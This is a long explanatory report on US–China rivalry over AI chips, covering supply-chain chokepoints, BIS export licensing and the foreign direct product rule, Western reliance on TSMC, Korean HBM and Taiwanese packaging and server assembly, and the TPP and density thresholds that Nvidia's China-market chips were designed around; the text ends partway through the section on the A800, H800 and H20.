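# US–China competition over AI chips: export controls and Western reliance on Asian manufacturing

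## How an AI chip is made, and how one country can restrict another's supply

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones; Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative. American companies design most of the world's fastest accelerators. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of those, South Korean companies supply most of the memory, and Chinese factories assemble many of the optical parts that link the finished machines. No country performs every step itself. Since October 2022 the US government has used this dependence to keep the best chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. The Chinese government has also used it, by restricting materials that Western suppliers need.

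### From design file to data centre

Take one of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The research group Epoch AI describes it as two large logic dies, which do the computing, wired to eight stacks of memory in a single package. A die is one rectangle of silicon with circuits on it. (People use "chip" loosely, for the bare die and for the finished package.)

Nvidia's engineers begin by deciding what the processor has to do, planning its architecture and testing the plan in simulation. They work in electronic design automation (EDA) software, which places and connects billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, and produces the finished design as a file. The United States leads in both chip design and EDA software, and the main suppliers of the software are Cadence and Synopsys.

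Nvidia, which owns no factory, then sends the file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. This division of labor is mainly financial. According to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*, design needs relatively little physical capital yet accounts for about half of the value added in the whole chain. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, ages quickly and is profitable only if it runs close to full capacity. A single designer usually can't provide enough orders for that, but a foundry can combine orders from Nvidia, Apple and AMD. The arrangement is efficient, but it also means that America's most valuable chips come from Taiwan, about 100 miles off the Chinese coast.

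The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and builds the circuits on it in dozens of layers over several months. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch away or deposit material where the pattern fell. A process node is a generation of this technology, labelled in nanometres. The labels once matched a real dimension on the transistor but no longer do, so transistor density is a better way to compare nodes. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, a 3-nanometre-class node, at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre, and the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 113 million.

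Printing finer patterns on a chip requires light with a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, but the densest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV). A factory with only DUV machines can print somewhat finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows output, raises costs and causes more errors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, reported that each one cost more than $150 million and took 18 months to build. Taiwan leads in making dense chips, with South Korea and the United States some way behind.

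Some of the dies on a finished wafer don't work. The share that do is the yield, and it depends heavily on size, because defects fall more or less evenly across the wafer and a big die is likelier to catch one. In the simplest model

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each; for its successor, the 950, Huawei cut them to about 400, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, that change would lift the yield from 26% to 45%. (Real losses are smaller, since designers can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.) There is a ceiling on size as well, at around 850 square millimetres, which is why Nvidia joins two dies to make one Blackwell.

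A fast processor is little use without a fast supply of data, which AI chips get from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of ordinary memory dies placed beside the logic. South Korea leads in HBM through SK Hynix and Samsung, with Micron in the United States third, and the Chinese company CXMT has started to produce it. Connecting the memory to the logic takes thousands of tiny wires, so both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Assembling these parts into one unit is called advanced packaging. Taiwan leads here too, and TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. Contractors called OSATs, such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China, package and test chips for other companies. China is much stronger in the simpler kinds of this work than in fabrication. A packaging failure is expensive because it wastes good dies and scarce memory.

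Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then mount the packages on boards with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling, and build the boards into servers and racks. One Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, so the racks have to exchange data quickly over distances at which copper cable works poorly. Optical transceivers link the racks instead. These are plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. American and Japanese companies are strong in making the lasers inside them, and Chinese companies lead in assembling the modules.

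### Chokepoints

Only some of these steps give a government leverage. These steps, called chokepoints, have few suppliers and take years to replace. A handful of companies assemble most AI servers, but other electronics manufacturers could learn the work fairly quickly, so a cut-off would do only temporary harm. EUV lithography is much harder to replace. According to The Substrate's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), Chinese efforts have reportedly produced partial EUV prototypes, but these are most likely far from reliable tools.

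The United States holds chokepoints near the start of the supply chain. It has about half of the world's chip design, two thirds of the design software and nearly half of the chipmaking equipment, but only a tenth of wafer fabrication, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has argued that export controls are possible because the United States and a few democratic allies were the only producers of advanced chips and many of their inputs. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints and concludes that the United States can achieve only a limited amount by acting alone. Washington therefore has to persuade these governments or find a legal way to reach companies on their territory, and it does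 both.

China's chokepoints are mostly in materials. It built refineries for rare earths, gallium and germanium at scale while other countries let theirs close, and a new refinery takes years to build. The elements themselves are not especially scarce in the ground. By July 2025 the US and China were using their leverage against each other. The US had begun to require licences for sales of chip design software to China, and China was holding up exports of rare earth magnets. The US dropped the software requirement that month after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

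Using a chokepoint may also weaken it, because the targeted country gains a reason to build a substitute. Critics of the US controls often make this argument. Defenders usually reply that China's government was already motivated, since it adopted a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the US began tightening controls. That seems right about the government's goal but less convincing about Chinese companies. Chinese AI developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training, as The Substrate notes, and they had little reason to settle for domestic chips while they could buy Nvidia's freely.

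### How export licensing works

An export licence is official permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and handles applications. It keeps a list of controlled items, described by their technical features. An AI chip falls under the strictest entry once its computing power passes a set threshold. Whether a controlled item needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

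A company can export a chip that requires a licence if BIS approves its application, and its chances depend heavily on how BIS reviews it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why the case is an exception. It reviews other applications case by case, with no default answer. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Blackwell, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions include tests by an independent laboratory in the United States. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when the answer isn't settled in advance. The change covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 sent to China from a third country still faces a presumption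 of denial.

Other controls apply to specific recipients. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says are "reasonably believed to be involved" in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Anyone sending US-controlled goods to or through a listed organisation needs a licence for the items specified in its entry, and BIS usually applies a presumption of denial. Because the list works by name, a business sold by a listed company may no longer be covered. Huawei, which was already listed, sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers.

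US export controls apply to factories in Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Suppose Huawei designs a chip in Shenzhen and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan and ship it to China, so that nothing crosses an American border. TSMC uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, so the rule treats the chip as a product of US technology. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to any company that uses US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, so TSMC needs a US licence to fill Huawei's order. In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to advanced AI chips made with US technology, which now need a licence to go to China, whoever ordered them.

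TSMC could in principle ignore the US controls, but it would put at risk its own supply of American machines, parts and software, and its largest customers are also American. A foundry can't easily avoid US tools either. BIS regards making chips above its thresholds without them as "extremely challenging". The agency has even applied its controls to chips from Chinese factories. In May 2025 it assessed that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US rules and warned that using them would also be a violation, though this is hard to enforce inside China.

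A customer can also deceive the foundry. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC-made logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer might understate what a chip can do, or order a die with slightly fewer than the 50 billion transistors that would raise a warning flag and have another company package it into something more powerful. BIS responded by putting the burden on the manufacturer. Under the latest version of the rule, from November 2026, foundries and packagers need a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

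### What the two governments say they want

Washington gives a military reason first for restricting chip exports. BIS argued in January 2025 that China seeks advanced chips and AI to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies, and that AI models could help design weapons of mass destruction, run autonomous weapons and speed up military decisions. It also cited surveillance and repression abroad. The other aim is to keep the US lead in AI. Around the start of 2025, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the US leads in AI and chip design, "and it's critical that we keep it that way", as quoted in AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

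The aim of slowing the Chinese military is a reason to sell China fewer chips, but the aim of keeping a technological lead can support selling either more or fewer. Some argue that sales fund American companies and keep Chinese developers dependent on them, while others argue that sales relieve the chip shortage that holds China back. BIS could therefore cite "technological superiority" in January 2026 when it made H200 sales possible, and national security in November when it set out to stop Chinese companies from renting similar chips abroad. The software-for-magnets trade doesn't fit either aim well, and some former US officials have objected to bargaining over security controls in exchange for trade concessions.

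China's declared goal is self-reliance. According to the journal American Affairs, the 2014 plan called for a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and in 2026 a vice premier still oversees the effort, with Huawei playing a leading role. Chinese officials describe the US controls as an attempt to hold back the country's development. After the November 2026 rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and of "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to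 AI chips* called the policy "technological containment".

China's aims of ending the controls and becoming self-reliant can conflict, though. In 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed for that market, Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy it. If Beijing had wanted only to end the controls, it would have let them buy the chip.

### Timeline

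People often liken the US rules to the country's tax code for their complexity and constant revision, as Reuters notes in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The main turns since 2022:

- August 2022: President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52 billion to boost chip production in the United States.
- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
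- October 2023: BIS widens the rules to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM and more chipmaking equipment with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the worldwide licensing scheme, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that its predecessor issued in January.
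- November 2025: Washington announces a trade deal with Beijing and suspends for a year a rule extending the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, as described in Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China.
- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips bound for data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

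## Who makes Western AI hardware: foundries, memory makers, packagers and server assemblers in Asia

American chip designers depend on the same Asian companies that the US government relies on to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the accelerators in Western data centres, and they could replace some of these suppliers much more easily than others.

### Leading-edge wafers

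TSMC earned 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung came second with 6.4% and SMIC third with 5%. Those figures understate TSMC's hold on AI, because they include the older and simpler chips that go into cars and appliances. At the leading edge TSMC makes more than 90% of all chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other producers, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. (Much lower figures also circulate. IDC (2026) expected TSMC to have 44% of the market this year, but IDC's market also includes companies that make their own chips.)

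Samsung and Intel aren't obviously behind TSMC in technology. Both had a 2-nanometre-class chip on sale in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's first was still months away, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung's was a phone processor and Intel's a laptop processor, both of which have small dies. Accelerator dies are much larger, which lowers the yield. At an illustrative 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 61% good dies for a phone chip of 100 square millimetres and 2% for an accelerator die of 800. A process that is good enough for phone chips can therefore be far from good enough for Nvidia's accelerators. Samsung still has a yield problem at 2 nanometres, and Counterpoint Research considers solving it the key to winning more advanced orders.

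Even with good yields at Samsung, Nvidia couldn't simply reuse the design file it had prepared for TSMC. Each foundry has its own design rules and its own library of ready-made circuit blocks. Engineers have to lay out the chip again for the new process, check it, order new masks (the stencils for lithography) and run test wafers. This usually takes a year or more, and Nvidia now replaces its flagship chip about once a year. Unlike TSMC, which only makes chips for others, Samsung and Intel also sell their own processors, so some customers would be handing their designs to a competitor.

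TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines also had no spare capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). By September, 2-nanometre wafers were short as well. Nvidia and Apple were taking the largest allocations, and Amazon's chip unit was getting more 3-nanometre capacity, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to customers that he had no more wafers to share, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, then used her turn on stage to ask for more.

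Despite this shortage, most customers have not moved to competitors so far. Samsung's foundry revenue grew 6% in the third quarter, while the market as a whole grew 13%.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of DRAM, which is ordinary working memory. SK Hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Over the same period, Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% and Micron's fell from 21% to 18%.

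To make a memory stack, the manufacturer grinds DRAM dies thinner than a human hair, runs thousands of vertical copper connections through them and bonds eight, twelve or more on top of a base die that manages data traffic. A fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack, so small differences in skill greatly affect how many stacks work. With twelve layers, a 99% success rate per layer produces 89% working stacks, while a 97% rate produces only 69%.

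The buyer then has to approve the product, which takes months of testing. SK Hynix set up production of HBM4, the newest generation, in September 2025 and sent Nvidia large volumes of paid samples. By January Nvidia had reportedly given it about two thirds of its HBM4 orders for the year, well above earlier expectations of a little over half. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) attributes this to high yields, stable quality and a long working relationship. Nvidia's engineers already know how SK Hynix's memory performs, and a bad batch would delay processors worth far more than the memory.

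Samsung, the world's largest DRAM maker, had fallen behind in HBM. It recovered with a design that runs well above the industry's standard speed. The design passed Nvidia's tests and began shipping early in 2026. By June, industry estimates put Samsung's share of the HBM4 for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators at 25 to 30% and SK Hynix's at 60 to 70%, with Micron supplying the small remainder, according to The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory*.

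Buyers can find a second source of HBM, and Samsung's share of the whole market more than doubled in a year. But Samsung is also South Korean, and South Korea's combined share rose from 79% to 83%. Micron is American but makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

All three companies have also moved production capacity to HBM from other memory, causing a shortage that has raised the price of ordinary DRAM, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group. Counterpoint Research found that the DRAM market was almost five times as large in the second quarter as a year earlier. AI servers also need plenty of ordinary DRAM for the general-purpose processors that work alongside the accelerators.

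### How CoWoS joins dies and memory

An HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand lines at once (2,048 in HBM4). An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many wires into a few millimetres, so CoWoS connects the two through a piece of silicon, on which a foundry can print wiring with the same methods it uses for chips. CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly.

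TSMC starts by making a wafer of interposers. In CoWoS-S, the basic version, each interposer is a single piece of silicon with copper-filled holes through it. Bonding machines place finished logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposers, and tiny solder bumps connect them. TSMC fills the gaps with resin and cuts the wafer into separate modules. It then mounts each module on an organic substrate, a small multilayer board that spaces the contacts widely enough for a normal circuit board, and tests the result. Each processor design needs its own interposer, matched to the position of every die and to the processor's power supply, as Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains.

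The interposer is very large because it has to hold everything that sits on it. Engineers measure it in reticles. One reticle is about 850 square millimetres, the largest area a single exposure can cover. TSMC now mass-produces CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 reticles for 2028, according to Mynavi News' *TSMCが米アリゾナ第5工場に着工、A14までの先端プロセスと先端パッケージングを米国内に集積* (2026). Going by area alone, a standard wafer has room for about 15 packages of the present maximum size but fewer than six of the 2028 size. The real numbers are lower because large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer. TSMC could therefore double the number of wafers it processes and still produce fewer packages.

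To make a silicon interposer bigger than one reticle, TSMC must also stitch several exposures together precisely. For the largest packages, it uses another version, CoWoS-L, which has small silicon bridges only where dies need dense connections and cheaper material everywhere else. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L.

Besides size, warping and slow testing limit output. Silicon and organic materials expand by different amounts when they heat up, so a large package tends to warp. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the generation before it, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. New test equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much chipmaking equipment as it had originally estimated.

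TSMC has still expanded very quickly. It doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so these are industry estimates:

| | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 | Tom's Hardware |

Demand may still exceed supply. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need an average of 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If the two latest capacity figures are year-end rates, as is usual, and growth is steady, TSMC's capacity would average about 167,000 wafers a month that year.

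### Who else can package AI chips

TSMC does about 90% of the industry's advanced packaging, according to Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan. In June 2026, TSMC's supply of CoWoS packaging fell about 20% short of demand. An executive at an equipment supplier told the site that Nvidia had secured more than half of the capacity, which pushed Broadcom and AMD towards independent packaging contractors (OSATs).

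TSMC doesn't fully share how CoWoS works, so the OSATs have had to develop their own processes, and chip designers have to adapt their packages to each one. Packaging mistakes can't be undone and waste hundreds or thousands of dollars per unit. "If it's broken, it's broken," an executive at ASE, the largest OSAT, told Domino Theory. Because HBM is also scarce, designers have good reason to stay with the packager that has the best record.

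ASE is spending about $10.5 billion on expansion this year, similar to what TSMC spends on advanced packaging. DIGITIMES expects ASE and its subsidiary SPIL to reach a combined 45,000 CoWoS-type wafers a month by the end of 2027, and the American company Amkor to reach 20,000. Much of the new work is on server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, which contain no HBM and are somewhat easier to package. The outside packaging companies leave TSMC more capacity for accelerators by taking these orders. DIGITIMES forecasts that companies will ship 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027 and that TSMC will still package 86% of them.

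Intel could become a more direct alternative. Its EMIB technology sets small silicon bridges into the substrate, so it doesn't need a large interposer. According to UDN, Amazon plans to use EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a new version of its TPU accelerator in 2028. When EMIB came up in July, Wei replied that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). While TSMC has more orders than it can fill, losing some to Intel would do it little harm.

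### What ran short in 2025, and what runs short now

Epoch AI tried to work out which of these inputs limited AI chip production in 2025. It estimated the world's supply of advanced logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS, and how much of each the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used. Together they used more than 90% of the CoWoS capacity and more than 90% of the HBM, measured by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies.

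Few of the underlying numbers are public, so Epoch AI estimated them indirectly. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre chips by estimated wafer prices, then scaled the result up to the whole market, of which TSMC has about 90%, to get 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, it started from Micron's published estimates of the market and arrived at $31.6 billion. For CoWoS, it used analysts' estimates of monthly capacity to get a total of roughly 600,000 wafers.

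On the demand side, Epoch AI added Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to its own estimates of chip sales, then converted the chips into wafers and memory using die sizes, yields and the amount of HBM in each product. It also allowed for production time. The foundry makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipping, so some of the silicon in 2025's chips dates from 2024. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number from a plausible range, and reported the median result.

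Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. That is probably right, but the two 90% figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. Hardly anyone other than AI chip designers buys HBM or CoWoS, so these four companies would have taken most of the supply even without a shortage. The 12% share of wafers, about 400,000, is better evidence, because most of the rest went into phones, computers and other products. To double their wafer supply, the AI companies would have had to outbid phone makers for another 12% of existing production, whereas doubling their packaging required TSMC to install new lines, because there was no existing capacity elsewhere for them to buy.

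The estimates could be off considerably, because Epoch AI infers chip numbers from revenue and leaves out any stock Google and Amazon held, which understates their use. But only an enormous error would close the gap between 12% and 90%.

Wafers have since become scarce too, partly because AI companies have moved their newest designs to 3 nanometres, where they compete with Apple for wafers. Some of that pressure may already have existed in 2025, hidden by an average across all nodes from 3 to 5 nanometres. Extra wafers from Samsung or Intel would have added little to AI chip output that year, because TSMC lacked the capacity to package them. They would help more today, if someone could package them.

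### Why Arizona's wafers go to Taiwan

TSMC's first factory in Arizona has been making 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and a second is due to start volume production in the second half of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In July 2026 the first factory produced some of the first American-made dies for Nvidia's GB300, an improved Blackwell. TSMC then flew them to Taiwan for packaging, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026).

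The reason is mostly timing. TSMC announced the Arizona site in 2020, when few customers needed CoWoS, and planned it as a place to make wafers. Demand took off only in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and the quickest way to add capacity was to expand in Taiwan, where TSMC already had the engineers and suppliers. Flying wafers across the Pacific is cheap relative to their value, so TSMC had little commercial reason to hurry to add packaging in Arizona.

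In early December 2026, TSMC still did all of its advanced packaging in Asia, according to Mint. At the groundbreaking for its fifth Arizona factory that week, TSMC confirmed that it would also package chips there but gave no starting date or capacity, according to Mynavi News. It had earlier planned to open its first Arizona packaging plant by 2029. Amkor, which signed a ten-year packaging agreement with TSMC in June, expects to begin production nearby in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026).

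GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that stopped pursuing leading-edge chips years ago, will make interposers for TSMC in New York state from 2028. However, these are only for CoWoS-S, one version of TSMC's advanced packaging, and the chips will still need bonding, assembly and testing. So for about two more years, American-made Nvidia dies will probably have to go abroad to be made into working accelerators.

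### Substrates, film, glass and circuit boards

Every package sits on an organic substrate, which takes many specialised suppliers to make. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are among the main producers. They build the substrate from layers of copper wiring separated by an insulating film. Almost all of the film for high-end processors comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that developed it from its work on amino acids.

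The core of the substrate contains woven glass cloth, which keeps it stiff. Large AI packages need glass that expands very little when heated, since otherwise the substrate would pull away from the silicon. The leading supplier is another Japanese company, Nittobo, which began as a textile business. A competitor would have to melt and spin the glass to very tight tolerances, then wait for substrate makers, packagers and chip designers to approve it in turn.

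These materials account for a small part of an accelerator's price, but a shortage of them can stop production. Global server shipments fell 0.8% in the third quarter of 2026, although forecasters had expected growth, because processors, memory and substrates were all in short supply. The figure comes from DIGITIMES, as reported in UDN's *研調：2026年第3季全球伺服器出貨季減0.8% 第4季Arm架構新機放量*.

Western companies rely directly on China for some of the large printed circuit boards that hold the packaged chips. AI servers need boards with dozens of layers and very clean signal paths. Victory Giant Technology, in Guangdong province, is a major supplier of boards for Nvidia's accelerators, and several Taiwanese board makers also have large factories in mainland China. Companies in other countries can make such boards, so China's position is weaker here than in rare earths, but replacing the Chinese suppliers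 quickly would be hard while every capable factory is busy.

### Server and rack assembly

DIGITIMES forecasts that Taiwanese companies will ship 89% of the world's servers in the fourth quarter of 2026, and that Quanta alone will ship a quarter of the world total. Foxconn, better known for assembling iPhones, leads in AI servers. Its chairman says it has reached a 40% share and is aiming for 45% as early as 2027, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026).

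The broker KGI (2026) estimates that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron together assemble 80 to 90% of Nvidia's big racks. It expects them and their smaller rivals to ship 65,000 to 70,000 racks in 2026, up from 25,000 in 2025. At 72 accelerators each, the racks shipped in 2026 would hold about five million chips. Wiwynn is the main assembler of AMD's competing rack, and KGI expects sales of 6,000 to 10,000 units in 2027. Wiwynn and Inventec also do much of the work on servers for the chips that cloud companies design themselves, according to TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026).

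Server assembly used to be fairly simple, but Nvidia's racks have made it harder. Each rack weighs more than a tonne, is liquid-cooled and contains thousands of cables, and the assembler has to test it as a single machine. The leading assemblers see Nvidia's designs early. They also influence the parts market, because component makers tend to build for whoever places the biggest order, as a small American server maker complained to Observer.

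Financing is another barrier, because assemblers pay for very expensive components well before their customers pay them. In the first nine months of 2026, Foxconn's operations used about $3.8 billion in cash even though its profits were rising. A small newcomer would struggle to finance that.

Server assembly is still the easiest of the four steps to expand or move. Wistron's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 144% higher than a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Neither a foundry nor a memory maker could have increased its output nearly that fast. New plants are also cheap by the industry's standards. Foxconn, for example, is spending $136 million to expand AI server production in Mexico.

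Server assemblers have already spread out across several countries. Foxconn is building AI server plants in Mexico and Texas (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness*, 2026). Wistron has chosen Fort Worth, Texas, while Wiwynn has a large plant in Malaysia and Quanta has one in Thailand. This gives American customers some protection against tariffs or trouble at a single site, but they still depend on Taiwan because a factory in Texas can't finish a rack until the accelerators arrive. Foxconn warned in November that chips, memory and some other key parts were in short supply and that demand would probably exceed supply in 2027 as well.

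### Europe

Europe supplies the machines that make the most advanced chips but makes very few of those chips itself. ASML builds its EUV lithography machines in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, and its most important suppliers are German. Inside the machine, a laser from Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, which gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors from Zeiss, which polishes them to within a fraction of a nanometre. ASML's light source comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, which is one reason the US government has a say in where the machines go.

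ASML sells its EUV machines mainly to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel. Goujon and colleagues note that Europe's own chipmakers Infineon, in Germany, and NXP, in the Netherlands, are strong in chips for cars and industrial equipment. Older nodes that don't need EUV are good enough for most of those chips. The main exception in Europe is Intel's factory in Ireland, which has EUV machines but mostly makes Intel's own processors.

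European companies that design AI chips therefore have them made in Asia, as Nvidia does. TSMC makes the Metis accelerator for Axelera AI, which is based in Eindhoven, near ASML, on a 12-nanometre process. TSMC also made the 7-nanometre AI processors of Graphcore, a British company that SoftBank of Japan bought in 2024. The French company SiPearl designed its Rhea1 processor for European supercomputers, with EU support meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and TSMC makes it on a 6-nanometre process.

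These companies have little choice. The main contract foundry in Europe, GlobalFoundries' plant in Dresden, makes chips at 22 nanometres and above, and the factory that TSMC and three European partners are building in the same city will not make chips below 12 nanometres. European designers also order far too few chips to keep a leading-edge factory busy. A company that built one in Europe would need Nvidia, Apple or AMD as a customer, and that customer would have to pay more than it does in Taiwan.

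## How US rules decide which chips China may buy

Since 2022, Nvidia has designed one chip after another to fall just under the technical limits in the US export rules, and BIS has usually responded by changing what it measures.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main measurement is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying the two puts different chips on one scale. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If the results differ, BIS counts the highest. (Datasheets often advertise a figure twice as large, for calculations that skip zeros. BIS ignores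 that one.)

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around, because a buyer could link several small chips that each fall below it. BIS therefore also uses performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Only silicon made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process counts towards the area. A small chip with a high performance density does as much work per square millimetre as a big one, so enough small chips can replace a big one.

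Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has fallen into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second category, which also restricts sales to China, covers data-centre chips below those limits that have either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Gaming and workstation cards are restricted only if their TPP is at least 4,800, whatever their density.

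These are the results for four Nvidia chips, based on datasheet figures, except that the B200's die area is an estimate:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | licence needed since April 2025 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | case-by-case review |
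| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside the second category on both measures, with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2.

### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it both reached 4,800 on what BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS meant the data-rate threshold to catch chips suited to training in large clusters, where slow links leave chips idle until data arrives from the others.

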